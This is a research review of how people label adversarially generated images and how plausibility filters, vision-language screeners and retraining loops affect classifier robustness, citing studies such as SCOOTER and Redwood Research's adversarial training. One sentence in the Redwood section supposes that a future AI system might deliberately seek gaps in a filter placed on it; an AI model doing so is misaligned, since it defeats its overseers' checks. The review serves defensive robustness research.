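$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *A* is the observed rate of agreement and *A*<sub>chance</sub> is the rate expected from how often the raters give each answer. Random answers score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

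Rates of agreement between filters and people also need to be corrected for the proportion of valid images. Riccio and Tonella report that their automated filters matched human judgements 78% of the time, but a filter that passed every image would have matched them more often, because people judged so many of the images valid.

### Options, raters and time

Raters who must choose a label will label every image, even images that show nothing. The table gives the chance that raters who guess at random will produce a majority label.

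| Options | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 63% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 28% | 9% | 1% |
| 48 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

With two options, an odd number of raters always produces a majority, so a study needs a stricter rule than a simple majority to detect guessing. Ten raters guessing at random would split nine to one or agree unanimously only about 2% of the time.

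Offering "none of these" does not fully solve the problem, because people differ in when they use it. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) let people rate every class at zero. In pilot runs with small photographs, a minority did so for every image that was not natural. The researchers then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class, asked them to rate any such class at 25% or more, and offered a $5 bonus for good performance. This removed the all-zero answers but discouraged people from reporting that they saw nothing. A study meant to test a filter should not tell participants that every image contains hints of a class.

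Time limits make people less accurate. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then covered it with a series of random patterns. People made mistakes even on unaltered photographs. With more time, the original class of most altered images was obvious. Short exposures help detect small influences on perception, but they understate how many images a labeller could recognise without a time limit.

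### Images on which two models disagree

Golan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether class-conditional generative models judge strange images as people do. Accurate models mostly agree with one another on ordinary test images, so those images reveal little about which model is most like a person. Golan and colleagues instead constructed images on which two models disagreed. For models *A* and *B* and digits *a* and *b*, they maximised

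$$c(x) = \min\big\{\,p_A(a|x),\; 1-p_A(b|x),\; p_B(b|x),\; 1-p_B(a|x)\,\big\}.$$

This score is close to 1 only if model *A* confidently detects *a* but not *b*, and model *B* confidently detects *b* but not *a*. As in Reznik and colleagues' study, the search did not require knowing the correct label, but here it started from random noise and could change every pixel freely.

The experiment compared nine MNIST models, including ordinary classifiers, two adversarially trained ones and a model by Schott and colleagues made up of ten autoencoders. Another generative model, a kernel density estimate, scored an image by how closely it matched the training images of each digit, pixel by pixel. All the models gave a separate probability for each digit, so they could report several digits or none.

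Golan and colleagues selected 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, or 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty observers saw all 820 images in different random orders. For each image, they rated the probability that each digit was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%.

Each observer gave 8,200 ratings, one for every combination of image and digit. Golan and colleagues calculated how strongly these correlated with each model's probabilities. The ten autoencoders had the highest average correlation. The next three were the kernel density estimate, a network that scores each digit by how well it can reconstruct the image, and a classifier adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget. The other five models, all conventional classifiers, had significantly lower correlations.

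The images help to explain the ranking. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people. One classifier had been trained to label scrambled digits, letters and pieces of photographs as "no digit", yet it still detected digits in meaningless images. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with one of the generative models, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people gave it the generative model's label. A filter is meant to find images like these, where the target classifier is confidently wrong and the scoring model is confident in the label that people would give.

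This result is more encouraging than those of the searches for high likelihood that ended in blank or blurred images. The search raised the autoencoders' score for one digit with no limit on the pixels, and still produced digits people could read. It also had to keep the score for another digit low, which probably ruled out images that fit every digit fairly well. The network that judged digits by reconstruction needed a separate correction because it was biased towards blank images.

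Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations for the autoencoders' success. Training ten ordinary networks, one for each digit, did not make their answers more like people's. A classifier using features from a network trained on ImageNet did no better than the autoencoders. The autoencoders also kept their advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

Even so, no model predicted an observer's ratings as well as the average of the other observers did. On the 100 ordinary digits alone, the autoencoders and the kernel density estimate predicted the ratings less well than the conventional classifiers did. A generative model can therefore predict human ratings better than a classifier on constructed images but worse on ordinary ones.

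The results on photographs were weaker. The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models and had two rounds, each with 30 people, 420 constructed images and 60 ordinary photographs. The ten autoencoders do not scale to these photographs, so Golan and colleagues used a hybrid model called JEM-20, which is trained both to classify images correctly and to assign real images a high likelihood. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the image in 20 steps to raise its likelihood.

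JEM-20 predicted people's answers best across all the images. On the constructed images alone, however, it was not significantly better than two adversarially trained classifiers, and on the ordinary photographs a conventional network pretrained on ImageNet did best. The kernel density estimate, which had come second on MNIST, came last.

The finding that a purely generative model best matches people applies only to small handwritten digits. The experiment compared judgements about which classes an image contained and set no threshold for rejecting images, so it did not measure a filter's precision or recall. It also did not include the diffusion models that are now the best generative classifiers.

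### Whether altered images look real

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a standard procedure for testing realism. They define an unrestricted adversarial example more narrowly than Song and colleagues, who require only that people's label differs from the classifier's. In the *SCOOTER* definition, an attack alters an original image *x*, which the classifier labels correctly, without a limit on the distance in pixels. The result *x′* must then meet three conditions:

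$$\arg\max_y P_H(y|x') = \arg\max_y P_H(y|x), \qquad f(x') \ne \arg\max_y P_H(y|x'), \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta$$

*P*<sub>H</sub> is the distribution of labels that people give, *f* is the classifier's label and *R*<sub>H</sub> is a person's rating of how modified the image looks. The altered image must keep its most common human label, fool the classifier and look about as real as unaltered images. Images generated from scratch fall outside this definition because they have no original.

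The study focused on the third condition. Participants rated images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw 50 real photographs from ImageNet, 50 images altered by one attack and six attention checks.

Before starting, participants had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake and spot the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Anyone who failed two or more attention checks was excluded. In the first of six experiments, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour-blindness test, although everyone invited had reported normal colour vision. Many failures on this test came from not choosing "I don't see a digit" when it was the right answer, which suggests that some people were careless rather than colour-blind.

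To test whether altered images look real, Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings of altered images and real photographs differ by no more than 0.2. They chose this tolerance from the variation in ratings of real photographs in their first three experiments. An ordinary significance test would not show that altered images look real, because it may find no difference if the study is too small.

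The study was completed by 346 people, who gave 17,300 ratings of real photographs and 17,300 ratings of altered images. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models. The last column gives the share of altered images that GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rated as modified.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Caught by GPT-4o |
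|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. The ratings also depended on which other images people saw. Real photographs scored about 0.9 to 1.0 when shown alongside the more obvious alterations, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images. Realism ratings are therefore hard to compare across studies.

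An image that fails this test can still be useful to a labeller. Natural Color Fool can tint a lizard bright red, which makes the alteration obvious but leaves the lizard visible. ACA's images are more doubtful, since Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Participants did not name the objects, so we cannot tell from the ratings how many images from either attack remained recognisable. A filter that rejected everything people rated as modified would probably discard many useful candidates.

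Automatic measures of image quality did not match the human ratings well. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures, most of which compare the altered images with real ones using a neural network's features. The combined score ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people rated its images as the least real. TOPIQ, which scores images individually, did better, but its correlation with the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three attacks. Such scores should not replace a human study of realism. Fazlija and colleagues did not test them against recognisability.

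### Vision-language models as a first screen

A vision-language model accepts images and text, so it can answer the same questions as a human labeller. Fazlija and colleagues turned their instructions for participants into a prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate each image separately. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks.

GPT-4o did much worse on the other two, AdvPP and ACA. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. It also missed 39% of ACA's images but only 11% of SemanticAdv's, although people found ACA's slightly less convincing. Its errors therefore do not just reflect how difficult the images are for people.

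Rating 2,966 altered images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for one human study. But GPT-4o was asked about realism, and a filter has to be based on what each image shows. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 was much worse than people at identifying what images showed, so filtering by its answers would have removed many images that people could label.

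Newer models may do better, but no study from 2026 appears to have tested them as filters for adversarial images. The closest evidence comes from *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators that uses vision-language models to judge the generated images. Three people answered each of 365 questions about these images, and the automatic judgement matched the majority answer 95.3% of the time. Agreement was no lower on the 234 hard questions (95.7%) than on the easy ones (94.7%).

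On 117 questions that depended on particular evidence in the image, a model's direct answers matched human judgements 68.4% of the time. Adding a step that tied the answer to that evidence raised agreement to 91.5%. A filter for adversarial examples could likewise require the model to locate the features that make the image a horse before accepting the label "horse".

None of these images came from an attack on a classifier, so the 95.3% probably overstates how well the method would work on adversarial candidates. Adding more models may not help much, because each pair of judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed more than 96% of the time, which suggests that they share many of their errors.

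### What people make of meaningless images

A dispute between two groups of psychologists shows that human labels can be misleading. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's answers to images that supposedly show nothing. Their first experiments used 48 of the fooling images made by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, such as a golden blob that a classifier labelled "bagel". Participants saw each image with the classifier's label and a random alternative, and guessed which label the classifier had given.

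Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone made the task harder, first by using the machine's second-ranked label as the alternative and then by offering all 48 labels at once. In another version, they stopped mentioning the machine and just asked "What is this?" The other experiments used images resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, and 3D objects with misleading textures.

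Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), reanalysed the data and calculated how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Images and task | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
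| Patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, original digit excluded | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

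The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on only two images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement under this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on at least half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they chose alternatives that shared obvious features with the image. A picture with a bright orange curve, which the machine labelled "volcano", came with the options "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Average agreement with the machine was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives it was 49.8%, apparently because people used colours and shapes to rule out unlikely answers without recognising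 the object.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the most convincing fooling image of each class with the least convincing one, agreement between people and the classifier fell from well above chance to below it, although the classifier was equally confident in both sets of images. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own images resembling television static. For these, agreement was no better than chance overall, and no individual image had agreement significantly above chance.

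People and classifiers may still have something in common despite these results. Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by hand to make the task difficult, and they accept that agreement in the original experiments was above chance. But a filter depends on how many images people can label, so average agreement is a more useful measure than whether agreement is above chance. Average agreement was low whenever people had many options.

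Zhou and Firestone also doubt that their participants recognised most of the images. They compare the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A forced choice records "dog" whether participants think they see a dog or only a resemblance to one. If researchers used these answers as labels, they would often conclude that the classifier had been right about a meaningless pattern, and retraining could reinforce the mistake.

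Dujmović and colleagues tested images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose between competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than chance, but they agreed with one another more than with the networks. People can therefore agree on a label because of one superficial feature, such as a colour, even if none of them recognises an object. Asking "What is it?" and then "Is it really one, or does it only resemble one?" would help to distinguish recognition from superficial resemblance.

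Both groups' results support checking each candidate individually. Zhou and Firestone could not predict which images people could decipher, and suggest that producing truly adversarial images may always require human validation.

### Small changes that shift people's choices

People can also be influenced by changes that leave a photograph easy to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs by up to 32/255 per pixel to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blurring of the human eye. During the brief exposures, people made more mistakes on these images than on photographs with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, so noise alone does not explain the extra mistakes.

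In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the changes influenced which wrong answer people gave as well as making the images harder to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found an effect with smaller changes and no time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, an attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other trials they chose the more truck-like version, which helped to rule out a general preference for the clearer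 image.

With changes of only 2/255 per pixel, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to make the images. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change, up to the largest tested, 16/255. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

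Ordinary labels are still reliable. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, they made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. The photograph's original content was much stronger than the added pattern. The human label for a clear, faintly altered photograph of a horse should therefore be trustworthy, and a filter should let the image through.

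The risk is greater for ambiguous images, where a weak influence could decide the answer. Suppose an image gives people no other reason to choose between two classes, and a pattern makes each person 52% likely to choose the classifier's wrong answer. The majority would choose that answer 54% of the time with five raters, 66% with 101, and 90% with 1,001. Adding raters reduces the effect of independent errors, but it also makes a label caused by a shared bias look more reliable.

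Such a bias would also hide the classifier's mistakes, because it makes people more likely to choose the same wrong class. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a mistake relative to the original photograph's label. A filter cannot use that definition, because it is partly meant to find images that no longer show their original class.

Human labels are best treated as measurements made under stated conditions, including the answer options and the viewing time. Keeping every answer, instead of only the majority label, shows whether a vote was unanimous or three to two. For altered photographs, researchers could also show one group of people the actual candidate and another group a version with the added pattern flipped. If the two groups give different answers, the pattern has probably influenced the label, and a majority vote is not enough to decide whether the classifier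 was wrong.

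## Training and testing on the labelled examples

Once people have voted on a candidate image, their votes show whether the target classifier misclassified it and how developers can use it in training.

| What people answer | Did the classifier make a mistake? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The intended class | Yes | Add the image with that label |
| The class that the classifier chose | No | Add it with that label, or leave it out |
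| A third class | Yes | Add it with the third label |
| Two classes in similar numbers | Unclear | Drop it, or use the spread of votes as its label |
| Nothing recognisable | There is no right answer | Drop it |

The developers then retrain the classifier and search again, because the new classifier has different weaknesses. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes this loop for classifiers that separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. Each round trains a classifier, finds inputs that evade it, and adds them to the training data. Those inputs are always labelled malicious, so nobody has to label them by hand. With images, the search can change the correct label, so someone has to check it.

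### Labels for images that divide people

If three people call an image a 4 and two call it a 9, its label can be 60% "4" and 40% "9". With *q*<sub>k</sub> as the share of people who chose class *k*, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log f(k\,|\,x),$$

which is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match those shares. The majority label would push the classifier towards complete confidence in "4". Five votes are only a rough guide, though. An image that divides the population evenly still gets a vote of 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time.

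Spread labels can greatly improve accuracy when a model supplies them. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) reports that, for classifiers trained on generated images, switching from single to spread labels raised the accuracy score on a dataset of cat and dog breeds from about 3 to about 80. Single labels had failed almost completely on that dataset, so the usual gain is probably much smaller.

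In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to the full five-step method, training their filter on people's answers. They steered a diffusion model towards digits that left one classifier undecided or made two classifiers disagree. They first asked 400 people whether each of 20,000 generated images was a digit at all. After excluding careless participants, they trained a small network to predict the share of "yes" answers. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers. Only new images that scored above 0.5 on this network went to the labellers. The final dataset has 19,943 images, and about six people named the digit in each.

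This filter learned directly from human answers, so it lacks a likelihood's built-in preference for blank or blurred images. But training it took about 138,000 usable judgements, more than the 117,000 used to label the digits. Collecting that many could still be worthwhile if many searches use the same filter.

Wei and colleagues then retrained five classifiers on equal parts MNIST and new images. Accuracy at predicting people's answers to the new images rose by about 20 points. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed overall, although the simplest classifier got worse. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

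They also ran a second search, using classifiers tuned to individual participants to find images that would make two particular people give different answers. It succeeded slightly more often than the first search. But the aim was to predict people's answers, so the study did not measure whether retraining left fewer mistakes to find. It also did not compare filtered images with unfiltered ones.

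### When generated queries beat ordinary data

Labelling generated images is worthwhile only if it teaches the classifier more than labelling the same number of ordinary ones. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, tested this with 5s and 7s, the pair of digits that Baum and Lang's labellers had found so hard to judge. They trained a GAN on unlabelled digits and a simple linear classifier on 50 labelled ones. In each round, the method searched for latent codes *z* whose images lay close to the classifier's boundary:

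$$\min_z \big|\,w^{T}\phi(G(z)) + b\,\big|$$

Here *G* is the generator, φ turns an image into features, and *w* and *b* are the classifier's parameters. People labelled ten images per round, and the classifier trained on them before the next search. The search looked for images the classifier was uncertain about rather than confident mistakes, but the loop is otherwise the same.

The generated queries improved accuracy when the test digits came from USPS, a different collection of handwriting. A classifier trained on all 11,000 real MNIST images got 70.44% of the USPS digits right. With 350 labels, using the generated queries gave higher accuracy than that, and higher than random sampling or choosing the real images closest to the decision boundary. In a separate comparison with 250 labels, accuracy was 76.42% with the generated queries and 67.87% with real images.

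When the test digits came from MNIST, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that the search kept producing nearly identical images near the boundary. A pool of real images eventually runs out of such points, so the method has to use others, but a generator can keep making them. A plausibility filter would not have fixed this, because it scores each image separately and every near-copy could be a believable digit. In the USPS test, using random real images in one round out of six worked better than using only generated images or only random real ones.

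Photographs were harder to label. Labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses. Some of those images showed neither, and labellers were told to skip them, which meant they were filtering out implausible images by hand. Current generators would produce fewer such images, but the results on digits suggest that better images alone would not guarantee a gain. The queries helped most when the test data differed from the training data, as in ReQueST.

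### Training without asking anyone

If the generator's labels are nearly always right, human labels add little. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) assumed that each adversarial image kept its original label. Its attack used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style (such as viewpoint, furniture or colour) and for fine random detail. The attack adjusted these controls until the classifier made a mistake. The classifier then trained on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

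On photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, the classifier's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on unaltered images and from 0% to 78.4% under the generator's own attack. The table compares this classifier with two others trained on different attacks. "Spatial" attacks shift parts of the image slightly, and "perceptual" attacks keep the altered image similar to the original, as measured by a neural network.

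| Trained on | Unaltered | Generator attack | Pixel attack | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-made examples | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Pixel attacks | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual attacks | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training on generated examples protected the classifier against a wider range of attacks than training on pixel attacks did. Training on perceptual attacks gave similar protection against several of them, but accuracy on unaltered images was more than 16 percentage points below the original classifier's. The generated examples also helped slightly on unfamiliar data. A classifier trained to tell cats from cars in one collection improved from 91.4% to 92.0% accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

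A user study supports the assumed labels. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class. The figure was 99.7% for changes to fine detail and 98.7% for changes to style, a few of which made the image unrecognisable. Poursaeed and colleagues do not report whether the labels were as reliable for attacks on the retrained classifier, which may require larger changes.

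They also limited the search to ten steps, to keep unrealistic images out of the training data. This limit is a crude filter that uses no plausibility score. It probably removed many images, because style changes took seven to nine steps on average to fool the classifier. Some of the removed images may have been perfectly recognisable.

Training on the type of adversarial example introduced by Song and colleagues raised accuracy on such examples from 13–16% to about 85%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three datasets. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer image quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since people had rejected roughly 9% to 16% of Song and colleagues' intended labels.

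The value of human labels depends on how often the assumed labels are wrong. At 2.5 cents per judgement, collecting three judgements for each of 10,000 images costs $750. This would correct about 80 labels if 0.8% are wrong, at more than $9 each, or about 1,500 if 15% are wrong, at 50 cents each. Labelling a few hundred images first would give an estimate of the error rate.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, also used assumed labels on a much larger scale. They trained classifiers entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever accuracy on real validation images stopped improving, they generated more images that the current classifier was uncertain about. On 100 ImageNet classes, training on 400,000 images generated this way worked as well as training on 3 million generated in advance, and on all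 1,000 classes, 640,000 worked better than 13 million.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that images the classifier got wrong when they entered the training data had been easier for it earlier in training. A single large batch of labelled mistakes can therefore go out of date, which is a reason to search again after each round of retraining. Choosing only the most uncertain images also improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. The researchers think that the hardest images included harmful outliers. A filter or human labels might remove those, but the researchers tested neither. Training on real photographs still gave much higher accuracy on the 1,000 classes, at 82.6% compared with 55.1% for their best generated set.

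### Repeated attacks on a text classifier

The most thorough test of repeated search, human labelling and retraining used text. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran three rounds of attacks on their classifier, which screens a story generator's output for injuries. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then a language model paraphrased these, and finally contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested words likely to fool the classifier. After each round, people labelled the results and the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far.

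To isolate the effect of the new examples, the researchers kept the training set at 166,210 passages by removing an ordinary passage for each adversarial one they added.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a mistake with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a mistake without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

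Mistakes in the final classifier took about twice as long to find, and they tended to involve less obvious injuries. The final classifier resisted most attacks designed for earlier versions. Attacks designed for it worked nearly as well on those versions, so its weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not removed. It missed as many injuries in ordinary passages as before, but there were only two misses to begin with, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

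The project did not test this kind of plausibility filter, and contractors could write continuations that the story generator would almost never produce. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* gives a practical and a theoretical reason for allowing this: enforcing plausibility would have slowed the work, and a future AI system might deliberately look for any gap in a filter placed on it.

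Unclear examples were still common. At the start of the tool-assisted round, labellers marked 40% of submissions as injuries, 30% as "Unsure" and 30% as harmless. By the end, after the contractors received feedback, the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%. The researchers trained on "Unsure" passages as if they described injuries. That makes sense when missing an injury is much worse than rejecting a harmless sentence, but when an image classifier has to choose between a horse and a dog, neither answer is safer.

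Collecting adversarial examples over more rounds may help more. Earlier studies with one to three rounds fixed some types of error but did not necessarily improve performance beyond adversarial tests. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set chosen by experts than models trained on ordinary examples.

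These projects also show why testing on the labelled examples can mislead. The original classifier fails on every adversarial example found by attacking it, because the search kept only its failures. A fair test of the retrained classifier needs a new search against that classifier, as well as ordinary images to check that retraining hasn't made it worse on them.

### The mistakes that nobody labels

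A filter makes testing even harder, because it rejects some unusual but recognisable images. The classifier never trains on them, and the measured failure rate leaves them out. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the filter passes 300, of which 240 are recognisable, but the 700 it rejects contain another 160 recognisable images. If the search started from 10,000 photographs and the classifier mislabels every recognisable candidate, the true failure rate under this search is 4%, but the rate measured from the labels is only 2.4%.

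The bias can grow when the loop repeats. Suppose retraining cuts the recognisable mistakes that pass the filter from 240 to 60 but leaves the 160 that the filter rejects unchanged. The measured number of mistakes falls by 75%, but the true number falls by only 45%, from 400 to 220.

Labelling a random sample of the rejected candidates corrects the count. A random 70 of the 700 should contain about 16 recognisable images. Each stands for ten rejected candidates, so the estimated total is

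$$240 + \frac{700}{70}\times 16 = 400.$$

The number in the sample will vary around 16 with a standard deviation of about 3.3 images, and roughly 95% of samples will contain between 10 and 22. For those samples, the estimated total would lie between 340 and 460, and the filter's estimated recall between 52% and 71%. Adding 70 labels to the original 300 is therefore enough to show that the filter misses a lot. Halving the error would take about 215 labels from the rejected group.

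Developers could sample more heavily from the candidates just below the threshold, where recognisable images are probably more common, and weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection. This requires every candidate to have some chance of selection. The Redwood researchers used a similar weighting to estimate how often injuries got past their classifier. Their weights ranged from 1 to 100, and they warn that missing a few heavily weighted mistakes could make the estimate much lower than the true failure rate.

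Developers can decide separately whether to correct the training data. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to remove the bias that comes from choosing which data to label. The correction helps simple models such as linear regression, but the uncorrected bias can help neural networks generalise. Developers could therefore weight the 16 images by ten when measuring failures, but add them to the training set without extra weight.

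Some test sets already use automatic selection. *CNS-Bench* (2025) generated 24,000 images of ImageNet classes under changing conditions. It removed images that matched the class name poorly, using a cut-off that about 90% of real ImageNet photographs would pass. It also removed images from starting points that had produced a bad picture. Together these steps left about 18,000 images. It then accepted those that a strong classifier and at least one of three others got right, and two people labelled the remaining 2,700 as "class", "partial class properties" or "not class". This saved much labelling, but checking a random sample of the removed and accepted images would show how many errors each step introduced.

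The generative model's output can also become less varied over time if developers retrain it on the images that pass its own filter. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes how models that train mainly on their own output produce fewer and fewer rare examples and reinforce their own errors. Adding real data in every round reduces the problem, but human labels alone would not, because people can correct only the images they see. Including the recognisable images from the random check would restore some of the lost variety.

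### When the rejected images appear in use

How much the bias matters depends on where the classifier will be used. A classifier that reads forms from one scanner, in conditions that match its training data, will rarely receive the kind of image that a good filter rejects. But a threshold may still reject some real images. If it rejects 5% of them, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest, the classifier's overall error rate is 3.4%. Its error rate on a test restricted to plausible images would be 2%.

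The gap widens when conditions change. A new camera, heavy snow or an unfamiliar style of handwriting can make low-scoring images common. The change in Zhu and Bento's USPS test was mild, but a classifier trained on every available MNIST image of the two digits still got almost 30% of the test images wrong.

An attacker can deliberately use images that the filter would reject, for instance by adding faint noise that may lower an image's likelihood. For a security test, the most important images to label may be those that fall below the threshold but are still recognisable.

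Even the corrected total of 400 does not give the error rate in everyday use, because it comes from a deliberate search for failures. Estimating that rate requires labelling a random sample of the images the deployed classifier receives, without any search or filter.
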